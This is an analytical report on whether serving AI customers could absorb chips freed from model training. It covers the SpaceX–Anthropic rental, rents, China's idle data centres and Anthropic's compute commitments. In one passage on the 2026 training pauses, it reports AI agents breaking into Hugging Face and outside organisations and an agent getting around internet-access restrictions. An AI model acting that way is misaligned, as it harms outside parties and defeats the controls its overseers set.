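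Software is hardly an obstacle for a developer that already trains and serves on Nvidia chips, but it can be a serious one on other hardware. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* traced poor results on AMD's chips to one missing function. Without it, the software had to copy cached text between the CPU's memory and the GPU one piece at a time, which made the CPU's memory almost useless for long agent sessions. Engineers can fix such problems quickly when they have a reason to. In SemiAnalysis' tests of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, an AMD chip's throughput rose 110-fold in 26 days, though from a very low level. An owner with thousands of freed AMD chips should therefore expect software problems to take weeks or months to fix.

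The last obstacle, the security of model weights, applies mainly when a developer runs its models on someone else's chips. A developer that moves its own cluster from training to serving keeps the weights in the same buildings. If it rents from a stranger, someone with access to the machines might copy a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. It can reduce the risk by renting a whole site and controlling access, as Anthropic could at Colossus 1, but this isn't practical for a few hundred chips in someone else's data centre. Small owners can still serve open-weight models, whose weights are already public, though they have to protect customers' data. Much of the scattered supply would therefore probably compete for the cheapest part of the market.

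### Chat, batch work and agents

These obstacles matter more when someone is waiting for the output. In tests of Epoch AI's example model and its close relatives, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* found that a million tokens cost 5.8 cents on a GB200 system that handled about 1,200 requests at once. With only 27 requests at once, users got faster answers, but the cost rose to 70.5 cents. A provider that promises quick replies has to leave a lot of its chips' capacity unused.

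Batch work, such as sorting a million documents by tomorrow morning, avoids nearly all of this. It can run in large batches, at night and at a distant site, and can restart after a failure. It is the kind of inference best suited to freed training clusters, but customers willing to wait usually want a low price, so batch work could keep the chips busy without supporting their rental price.

It is less clear whether training hardware suits long agent tasks. Stratechery argues that once agents work without a person waiting for them, speed will matter much less than memory, and slower chips with cheaper memory will be good enough. But OpenAI argues that agents need fast responses because they work through many steps in sequence and the delays add up. An agent that writes 15,000 tokens over 30 steps takes about seven minutes to write them at 35 tokens per second, and a little over one minute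 at 200. A programmer waiting for the result would pay for the faster speed, but a company running the job overnight would not. Stratechery concedes that coding still needs a person to check the work, so the large market it expects for slow agents is still a forecast.

Newer chips suit agents better than freed H100s do, because agents' long histories fill an H100's memory. SemiAnalysis tests chips by replaying coding sessions in which the median request has 140,000 tokens of input. In one of these tests, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* found that the B300 served 12 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100, though it adds that old hardware can remain competitive when few requests run at once. Moving part of the cached text to ordinary memory or disks also helps older chips. If most growth in demand comes from agents, customers would take freed Blackwell chips such as the B300 much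 more readily than freed H100s.

### Chips built only for inference

Freed GPUs would also have to compete with chips designed for inference alone. Some of these keep the model in very fast memory on the chip itself, including Groq's design, which Nvidia acquired in a $20 billion deal in December 2025. AI Central reports that the Groq 3 reads 150 terabytes per second from its memory, about seven times as much as Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin. But each chip has only half a gigabyte of this memory, so Kimi K2.6 would fill about 1,000 of them, and Nvidia pairs them with GPUs, which hold the cached text. Cerebras turns a whole silicon wafer into one chip with 44 gigabytes of fast memory. In Stratechery's view, Cerebras chips make little sense once a model or its cached context outgrows that memory.

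These designs can take customers who pay extra for speed. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, no GPU reached 200 tokens per second per user in agent sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Different software can bring GPUs closer to these designs' speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a program called TileRT, already used by two Chinese developers, that reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s with a different model, GLM-5, and shorter requests. TileRT serves only one request at a time, so it is very expensive per token.

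Chips designed for a low cost per token are the bigger threat to freed GPUs. OpenAI designed one, called Jalapeño, with help from Broadcom. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), the company planned to use it for customers' queries by the end of 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI* reports that the chip has 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak performance per watt of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. OpenAI produced that figure itself, using the chips' published power ratings. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) offer some outside support in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, which describes SemiAnalysis' benchmarking of the chip in OpenAI's labs. They judge it better than Blackwell.

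An advantage of that size isn't enough to make a new inference chip cheaper to use than a freed GPU. The H100's running cost is about a third of its full cost. If the same holds for the GB200, a new inference chip, purchase price included, has to serve about three times as many tokens per dollar as a new GB200 to undercut a freed one, which costs its owner only power and upkeep. So a developer with idle GB200s has little reason to order more inference chips. But the inference chips OpenAI has already bought also cost it only power and upkeep, and they use less power per token. OpenAI would serve its customers on those first, leaving fewer customers for the GPUs it took off training.

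The GPUs are more flexible, however. SemiAnalysis points out that operators can move them between prefill, ordinary decode and fast decode by changing software, while changing the mix in a fleet of specialised chips takes months of physical work. Buyers who are unsure what customers will want after a training cut might therefore prefer to rent GPUs, even at a somewhat higher cost per token.

### Moving chips back to research

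Compute used to serve customers can be moved back to research, and reinforcement learning makes this easier because rollouts are inference. Epoch AI assumes that pre-training uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic rate and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 percent, so reinforcement learning loses less than pre-training does on chips without the best network. A developer could generate rollouts at night on the GPUs that serve users by day and calculate the weight updates on a smaller, tightly connected cluster. The developer would have to send new weights to the serving GPUs regularly, but sending 500 gigabytes takes only about 40 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

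Inference-only chips can also produce rollouts, although they may not be able to update the weights. Pre-training is harder to move back, since it needs tens of thousands of chips that exchange results at every step, and servers spread over many sites can't do that efficiently. A former training cluster could return to pre-training within weeks if its owner had kept the network intact and hadn't promised customers years of access to the chips.

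## What happened when training compute was freed

Several owners have had to find a new use for capacity they had meant for training. The best-documented case is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trained its model Grok. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and in May rented the whole site to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

### The Colossus 1 rental

Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May. It was to get over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, with more than 300 megawatts of power, within the month. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* draws on a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities and puts the mix at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. That is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40 percent of what Epoch AI thought SpaceX had at the end of 2025. If the world's stock was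 tripling each year, the deal covered only about 1 percent of it by May.

SpaceX published the terms two weeks later, when it filed to sell shares to the public (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Over the full term, the payments would come to nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

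By then the deal had already grown. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* quotes Tom Brown of Anthropic, who wrote on the day of the filing that the company would also take GB200s in Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer and larger site. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a comparison of the two companies' filings by the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), the agreements in SpaceX's final prospectus, from June, covered about 325,000 GPUs at the two sites, and neither side could give notice in the first three months.

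Anthropic's customers had been facing "aggressive rate caps," according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code on its paid plans, removed the tighter peak-hour limits for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised the API limits for its Opus models.

The timing makes this weaker evidence of absorption than it seems. Anthropic is very unlikely to have been running Claude on 220,000 new GPUs that morning, and it also credited its other recent compute deals. It may have held some capacity in reserve and released it once it knew more was coming.

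SpaceX had a whole data centre to spare. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said it "had already moved training to Colossus 2" (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*), and Grok couldn't fill the site because use of the chatbot had reportedly dropped (The Next Web, *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*). SpaceX also needed the income, as its AI segment lost roughly $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*).

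Some of these chips may have been serving customers before the deal. The night before the announcement, xAI gave users of eight older Grok models less than two weeks' notice that it would shut them down. Willison wondered whether xAI had been running those models at Colossus 1. If it had, part of the deal only replaced xAI's inference with another company's, and that part doesn't show whether inference can absorb training compute.

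### Whether the site was bad for training

Tom's Hardware also attributes the rental to Colossus 1's poor performance in training. Chips in a training run wait for each other at every step, so GB200s that share a job with H100s are idle part of the time. Tom's Hardware blames this for xAI's reported utilisation of 11 percent, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google. If the site was nearly useless for training, the rental is poor evidence of what would happen after a training cut, because a cut would also free clusters that train models well.

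The 11 percent figure doesn't support that reading. The Information attributes it to a person who saw an internal memo. The figure is the fraction of peak arithmetic that xAI got out of its chips, so it doesn't mean that 89 percent of them were idle. It also covers xAI's whole fleet of around 500,000 GPUs, more than twice the number at Colossus 1. Reinforcement learning could explain a figure this low even on identical chips, since 11 percent is within the range that Epoch AI assumes for that kind of training.

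Mixing chip types also wastes too little compute to explain the gap. If xAI ran one job across the entire site and gave each chip the same amount of work, the 20,000 GB200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, would slow to the H100s' pace. The site would then do the work of 220,000 H100s instead of 250,000. This 12 percent loss would lower a utilisation of 40 percent to about 35 percent. xAI could avoid most of it by giving the faster chips more work per step or by running separate jobs on them.

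Connecting three generations of chips may cause other delays that this calculation leaves out. But xAI did train models at Colossus 1, and Musk gave a simpler explanation, that SpaceX had a better site for training and no longer needed the old one. A developer that cut its training budget would probably also give up its oldest cluster first, so in this respect the case is a fair guide to what would happen after a small cut.

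### What the chips earned

SpaceX disclosed a single monthly price for both sites. Dividing it by the number of chips and by 730 hours a month gives an hourly rent per chip, which can be compared with Google's later deal and with Mirae Asset's estimate of what Colossus 1 could earn at typical lease rates.

| Deal or estimate | GPUs | Payment | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirae Asset's estimate for Colossus 1, via Tom's Hardware | 220,000 | $5–6 billion a year | $2.59–3.11 |
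| Anthropic, Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, June terms | 325,000 | $1.25 billion a month | $5.27 |
| Google, site not disclosed | 110,000 | $920 million a month | $11.46 |

Anthropic's $5.27 per GPU-hour was well above the market rate. H100s rented for $2.35 an hour on one-year contracts in March, and B200s rented for $4.95 an hour in late April. If the 105,000 extra chips were all GB200s, and if H200s rented like H100s and GB200s like B200s, the same fleet would have cost about $3.35 per GPU-hour, so Anthropic paid over 50% more. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX could charge a premium to customers who needed compute immediately.

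However, it isn't clear that the freed chips earned this premium, because Anthropic may have paid ordinary rates for Colossus 1 and far more for the newer chips. If it paid Google's rate for the 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, the rest comes to $2.31 an hour for each chip at Colossus 1, compared with about $2.60 at market prices. So the chips SpaceX had stopped using for training probably rented for between a little under the market price and well over it. Even the low end is close enough to the market price to count as absorption, provided the chips went to paying inference work.

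### Whether Anthropic used them for inference

Anthropic said the capacity would directly benefit Claude Pro and Max subscribers, and xAI described the plan in nearly the same words. However, *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, says the capacity is for both training and inference.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool. If subscribers' requests move to Colossus 1, the Amazon or Google chips that handled them can go to research. Every chip SpaceX supplied would be serving users, as promised, but the deal would also increase Anthropic's training.

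Anthropic's third-quarter accounts suggest that this happened on a large scale. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from the amended filing that compute spending rose by $4.3 billion to $9.9 billion, including $5.0 billion for costlier short-term compute. SpaceX received almost the same amount, $5.03 billion, from its largest customer. Its filing doesn't name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. SpaceX's chips therefore probably account for most of the increase.

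Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the same quarter. If all the additional compute had gone to paying customers and brought in almost $7 of revenue per dollar, as in the first half, revenue would have risen by nearly $30 billion. Even if the new chips cost twice as much for the same work, it would have risen by about $15 billion.

Most of the new compute must have gone elsewhere or brought in much less per dollar than usual. Some probably went to research, and some went to flat-fee subscribers whose limits Anthropic had raised. New capacity also takes time to fill, so customers may have used more of it later in the year. But compute was scarce, Anthropic was eager to buy it, and its users had been complaining about limits for months. Even so, the revenue that followed was far short of what the chips could have earned at the usual rate.

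### From spare chips to a rental business

Google agreed in June to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs from October 2026 through June 2029 for $920 million a month, or roughly $30 billion in total. The Next Web quotes Google as calling this "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its agent platform for businesses, where demand had been higher than it expected. Google owns more AI compute than almost anyone, so its willingness to pay more than twice the market rent is good evidence that it was short of chips for customers.

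SpaceX's deal with Google is weaker evidence about freed compute. SpaceX didn't say which site Google would use, and it still had to deliver the chips. If it failed to do so by 30 September, Google could cancel after a one-month grace period or accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. These terms suggest that SpaceX was more likely installing new hardware than renting out idle hardware.

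SpaceX was building quickly. In August, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that Colossus 2 would grow to 1.5 gigawatts and about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of $58 billion. That is around seven times the computing power of Colossus 1. Orders for new chips rose, partly because the rentals were going so well, whereas they would fall in a training cut caused by nervous investors.

The agreements with Anthropic expanded again over the summer. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, though IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* stresses that this is a ceiling SpaceX is not guaranteed to reach. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The AI segment took in less than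 half that in all of 2025.

Developers with spare chips have mostly tried to rent them to other developers. Most of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from renting capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Reflection AI is a startup that develops open-weight models, so it probably wants the chips mainly for training. Meta was also reportedly in talks to lease compute to Anthropic, a deal Quiroz-Gutierrez says could be worth up to $10 billion over two years.

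SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that if its agreements with Anthropic ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce. It had a legal reason to say this, since it was arguing that its business didn't depend on the contracts and that it therefore didn't have to publish them. The claim about redeployment was plausible that summer, but it assumes that the shortage continues.

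The 90-day clause would matter a lot if the shortage ended. Sridhar Tayur, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that customers could walk away if cheaper capacity became available. If other developers cut their training and market rents fell by 30 percent, Anthropic could threaten to leave, and SpaceX would have to accept about $930 million less a month or look for new tenants in a falling market. The lower price would affect this contract within months, although it formally runs until 2029.

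Anthropic would probably give up SpaceX's chips first. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable and take-or-pay. The SpaceX agreements become cancellable in January and March 2027, so with 90 days' notice they could end between April and June. Cape Fear Advisors also expects Anthropic to drop this capacity first, because it is expensive and Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute as its own long-term capacity arrives.

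On 11 November, an account on X posted a summary of a meeting where Anthropic supposedly told analysts that the SpaceX contract wouldn't extend beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice.

### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2026 look like a cleaner test, because customers kept buying while some training stopped. OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its models breached outside organisations during tests.

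Neither company seems to have said publicly what it did with the freed compute. The compute could have gone to customers with little delay, since rollouts already run on machines set up for inference. But neither company stopped all its research. A developer that pauses one kind of training can use the chips for other experiments, which are usually waiting for compute, and serve no additional customers.

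The chips freed by the pause could have gone to Codex, whose use had grown tenfold since early August. But OpenAI was also receiving large amounts of new hardware during those months, and it could have served that growth with the new hardware alone.

OpenAI's broader pause in September is even harder to interpret because it reduced inference as well as training. After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which those models used tools. Agents depend on tools and account for some of the most compute-intensive inference, so OpenAI had less inference work for the freed chips.

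Chip rental prices can't show whether inference absorbed the freed compute. They were still far above their January level in late October, but OpenAI holds most of its chips on long contracts and had good reason to keep them for when training resumed. Even if the paused clusters had sat idle, OpenAI wouldn't have offered them for rent.

### Microsoft's abandoned leases

In early 2025, many investors took Microsoft's withdrawal from data-centre projects as a sign that AI demand was weakening. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported in February that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. In March they said it had dropped projects in the United States and Europe totalling about 2 gigawatts over the previous six months. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to chips, that would have powered around 1.5 million GPUs.

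The analysts mainly blamed Microsoft's decision not to support additional training for OpenAI. Two months earlier, Microsoft had given up its position as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, and OpenAI had announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres with other partners. OpenAI's training was moving to other suppliers, so total demand for training compute hadn't fallen.

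Other companies quickly took the sites. TD Cowen said Google had taken over sites abroad and Meta had done so in the United States. The prices they paid aren't public. Both companies were expanding their own training at the time and had large businesses that could use the capacity for other things, so their interest doesn't show that inference alone would have filled it.

Microsoft soon ran short of capacity. In April 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, said she expected AI capacity to remain tight beyond June. In September Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, a smaller cloud company, at least $17.4 billion for capacity over five years, and in October Hood said she expected capacity to remain tight until at least the middle of 2026. Evidently, a company that drops training capacity because it expects a surplus can badly underestimate its customers' demand.

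Microsoft had given up buildings and power, though, and most of the projects were still unfinished. A landlord can delay construction or wait for another tenant, but the owner of a million GPUs has already paid for them and loses money every month they sit idle. Freed chips should therefore push prices down more than abandoned leases do.

### China's idle data centres

In China, many owners had surplus computing capacity to sell at the same time. During 2023 and 2024, local governments and companies announced more than 500 data-centre projects, many of them for training AI models. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited reports in the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr that up to 80 percent of the country's new computing resources were unused. That July, Reuters reported utilisation of about 20 to 30 percent. Neither figure appears to come from a systematic count, and "up to 80 percent"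 may describe the worst sites, so average utilisation could be considerably higher.

Part of the cause was that many of the dozens of Chinese companies building their own large models gave up when they couldn't keep pace with the leaders. After the developer DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, small companies had even less reason to train their own. Customers who might have rented a cluster for months to train a model now wanted to run someone else's.

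MIT Technology Review reported that the rent for a server with eight H100s in China had fallen from about 180,000 yuan a month to 75,000. That is a drop of 58 percent, to roughly $1.80 per GPU-hour. The retreat from training caused only part of the fall, because H100 rents also dropped sharply outside China as Nvidia's production caught up with demand. Still, a Chinese developer that went on training could rent more than twice as much compute for the same money, which is a training overhang.

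Demand for inference was growing quickly at the same time. Chinese companies rushed to order Nvidia's H20, a chip that suits inference fairly well, to run DeepSeek's models. They bought new chips while others sat unused. The reasons usually given are the idle sites' locations, the quality of their chips and their operators' inexperience.

Many of the sites were in western provinces, where electricity is cheap but customers are far away. Few users would have noticed the delay caused by distance alone, so slow or expensive network connections may have been a bigger problem. Chip quality probably mattered more than either. Some centres had installed Chinese accelerators with immature software, or a mixture of chips that didn't work well together, and a customer with a model written for Nvidia's chips would have needed months to adapt it.

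Some of the Chinese operators made the idleness worse because they were property or manufacturing companies that had entered the business for subsidies or to impress investors, and they had neither the engineers to run a cloud service nor existing customers. A leading American developer that cut its training would have good chips, skilled staff and millions of users. The Chinese rates of idleness are therefore too pessimistic a forecast for OpenAI or Google, although they may be a fair warning about small AI startups that have rented more servers than they need.

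The government responded by trying to connect the idle sites. Reuters reported in July 2025 that officials were planning a national network to sell surplus computing power, with common technical standards by 2028. It also reported that over 100 projects had been cancelled in 18 months. It is unclear how many of the empty centres have since found customers. Chinese companies were still renting Nvidia chips elsewhere in Asia in 2026, until new US export rules stopped them, so the spare capacity at home evidently hadn't met their needs.

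### One seller or many

Anthropic, Google and Meta, three of the five leading developers, took nearly all of the capacity that SpaceX and Microsoft gave up. If all five leading developers halved their research compute, these three would be selling capacity too. The freed compute would then have to go to buyers outside the group or to growth in the five developers' own inference.

Such a cut would also have freed much more compute at the end of 2025: 1.5 to 2.0 million H100-equivalents, six to eight times as many as Colossus 1 contained. SpaceX needed only one customer for that site. In an industry-wide cut, several sellers would be offering similar chips to the same customers, and each would have a reason to undercut the others before rents fell further.

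Only the Chinese surplus had this structure, and it led to low rents and idle chips despite rapid growth in inference. But the sellers there had worse chips and fewer customers than the leading American developers, so the Chinese case probably overstates how far prices would fall. The Colossus rental understates the fall, because it took place while rents were rising and the buyer was expanding its research.

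SpaceX may provide a better test in 2027. If Anthropic gave notice, SpaceX would have more than 500,000 H100-equivalents to rent out. The rent it could then get would help show whether inference demand could absorb that compute, particularly if other developers had cut their training by then.

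## What happens if customers and investors retreat together

In every case so far, even China's, demand for inference was growing when training compute became available. If customers and investors retreat together, that demand might be shrinking instead, because AI developers and many of their customers depend on the same investors and on the same belief that AI will keep improving.

Part of this happened in November 2026, when investors pulled back. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, its largest one-day drop since April 2025, after US elections that investors expected to slow data-centre construction (Lee, *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears*). By 25 November, CoreWeave's bonds were yielding almost 18 percent (Reuters, *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*). Anthropic, which had gone public at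 $83 a share the week before, was already trading well below that price, though by early December it was 45 percent above it.

Customers didn't clearly retreat when investors did. Revenue at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rose 39 percent in the third quarter, its fastest growth in almost five years, according to the German market report *Alphabet Aktie, Amazon Aktie, Microsoft Aktie* (2026). But that quarter ended before share prices fell, so the figure can't show how customers respond to such a fall.

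### How much inference depends on investors

Startups that buy tokens with venture money are the most direct link between funding and inference, and the hardest to measure. Anthropic doesn't separate them from other companies in its customer counts. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over the year to September. Anthropic's revenue in that year was about $35 billion, so these customers could account for as little as 7 percent of it or for most of it. If many of them are young companies funded by venture capital, a few dozen failures would noticeably reduce Anthropic's revenue.

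Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms brought in 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), which relays Reuters. The two companies resell Claude to many customers of their own, so this revenue is less concentrated than it sounds.

Some buyers would leave because of the training cut itself, since other developers pay for Claude's outputs to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that this raises doubts about how durable Anthropic's revenue is, and that the amended filing gives no further detail on the effect. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation.

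Free use is easier to estimate. Tom's Hardware calculated that free use made up at most 21 percent of Anthropic's spending on serving in the first half of 2026, and at most 7 percent of the company's total compute spending. Ending free access would release at most about a fifth as much compute as halving research would.

Flat-rate subscriptions also look less dependent on investors than complaints about heavy users suggest. Businesses that pay by use brought in about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That leaves about $3.2 billion, presumably most of it from subscriptions. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving all its paying customers, so the $3.2 billion would have covered the cost even if all of that spending had gone to serving subscribers. Some heavy users surely cost more than they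 pay, but revenue from other subscribers makes up the difference.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. A year earlier it kept 12 cents and 2 cents. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* claims that AI usage is still partly subsidised, which would have been a fair description of Anthropic in the first half of 2025.

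OpenAI's margin is less certain. Early in 2026 its projected inference cost for the year was $14.1 billion, according to Sacra, and by the end of September its annualised revenue was close to $50 billion. Comparing a full year's cost with revenue late in the year overstates the margin. But even if inference was costing twice the projected rate by then, OpenAI would have kept about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue. It probably spends relatively more on free users than Anthropic does, but they have begun to bring in money through advertising in ChatGPT, which recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

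Companies that are only trying AI out could stop quickly, since most pay by use and have little to cancel. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a survey of 180 senior technology executives at large US companies, in which 73 percent expected to raise their AI budgets and none planned a cut. But the survey ended in July, and companies revise budgets when business turns bad. Most of the spending is also very new. Anthropic's existing customers were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier, so if they returned to their earlier spending, it would lose almost nine-tenths of that revenue.

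The autumn offered a small test of Polar's worry, posted on LessWrong, that customers leave once models stop improving. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had a lacklustre debut, and the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook and roughly unchanged from two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. So a disappointing model stopped growth but didn't reverse it. Token use may even have risen, since OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage had increased, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

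This is weak evidence about an industry-wide halt. Customers who found GPT-6.2 disappointing could buy Claude instead, but if every developer stopped training, there would be no better model to move to, and each company might keep its customers for longer. On the other hand, two months is a short time, and customers who expect a better model next spring have a reason to stay. Absorbing the freed chips would require inference demand to grow, so even flat demand would be a problem.

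### How much a customer retreat would add

This table is a rough stress test based on Anthropic's first-half accounts. Each row assumes that Anthropic halves its research and internal use, which took about 66 percent of its compute. The falls in paid use are also assumptions. The last column shows how much serving would then have to grow to use every chip again.

| What customers do | Serving left, share of all compute | Compute without work | Growth needed in serving |
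|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 34% | 33% | 2.0 times |
| Free access ends | 27% | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Free access ends and paid use falls by a fifth | 21% | 46% | 3.1 times |
| Free access ends and paid use falls by half | 13% | 54% | 5.0 times |

Research still accounts for most of the idle compute in the last row. The larger change is in the growth needed to fill it, which rises because the surplus is larger and the customer base is smaller. For paid use to halve, customers would only have to return to their spending of a few months earlier. Half of third-quarter revenue is about $8.5 billion, which is more than Anthropic took in during the first quarter of 2026.

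### What developers have promised to pay

A developer with too many chips can't simply hand them back. Tom's Hardware reviewed the contracts in Anthropic's October filing and found that seven have stated dollar amounts.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2bn | No, except on default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
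| Google | at least $114.5bn | Only after a material breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | Only after a material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | Only after a material breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | up to $44.6bn | Only after a breach, late delivery or poor availability |
| Lambda | about $41.3bn | Only after a breach or late delivery, but either side can end $34.9bn of it if Lambda doesn't secure its site in time |

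Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary because they include different deals. These seven amounts add up to $637 billion, the figure Kahawatungu gives. Tom's Hardware reached $782 to $807 billion by adding two deals without fixed amounts: an estimated $125 to $150 billion for more of Google's chips and $20 billion for AMD's.

Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases, mostly of compute, was $900.9 billion in an amendment on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that the nearly identical total from a week earlier left out another $150 to $175 billion in possible payments under deals without fixed amounts. Anthropic must therefore have over $250 billion in obligations beyond the amounts in the table.

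SpaceX's contract makes up 19 percent of the $637 billion, so about four-fifths of the money is hard to escape. Reuters found nearly the same proportion in an earlier, confidential prospectus, in which about 80 percent of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than Anthropic owes its suppliers. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It owes its suppliers $70.7 billion for the 12 months from the end of September. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year, so it has to grow just to pay for compute.

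Anthropic does have large cash reserves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at about $132 billion at the end of September. It then closed its share offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), raising roughly $92 billion before fees at $83 a share, excluding a private placement. The total of $224 billion would cover the first year's commitments three times over. Payments then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030, but a slump in 2027 wouldn't by itself leave Anthropic unable to pay.

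Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can meet its obligations if demand falls short. This is only mildly reassuring, because the company's minimum purchase commitments have since grown from about $55 billion to $314 billion.

OpenAI looks more exposed than Anthropic. It has committed to around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, about 15 times its annualised revenue, while Anthropic's commitments through 2030 are less than seven times its annualised revenue. OpenAI reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. That would last almost three years at the $45 billion cash burn expected for 2026, but the burn will rise as more of the contracts begin. Investors have also become less generous, and OpenAI recently reduced both the size of its latest funding round and its target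 valuation.

### What take-or-pay contracts do to a training cut

A developer that stops research on chips rented under take-or-pay contracts still owes the full rent, so it saves money only on staff and on compute it can cancel. Even if it runs short of money, it has little reason to leave the chips idle. It would use them to serve customers if it could find any, and otherwise carry on with research.

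Investors can refuse to pay for more chips, but they can't undo the contracts developers have already signed. A funding cut might therefore free much less compute in the first year or two than you would expect from the research budget.

A fall in customer demand could even increase training. If it left a tenth of Anthropic's chips idle, the company's researchers could use them at no extra cost. Anthropic would then have its own training overhang, which rental prices would not reflect because the chips would never reach the market.

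The chips that did reach the market would come mainly from contracts that customers can end early. By far the largest is Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. Ending it once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed compute would save Anthropic $37 billion a year, over a third of what Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic's five largest deals will cost.

If a developer couldn't pay at all, its suppliers would get their chips back, and how those chips were used next would depend on the hardware. Microsoft or Lambda could offer Nvidia GPUs to almost anyone. Google's and Amazon's own chips run software that fewer outside customers use, so Google and Amazon would probably use more of those chips for their own models and services. Broadcom has no large AI service of its own and would need to find another customer.

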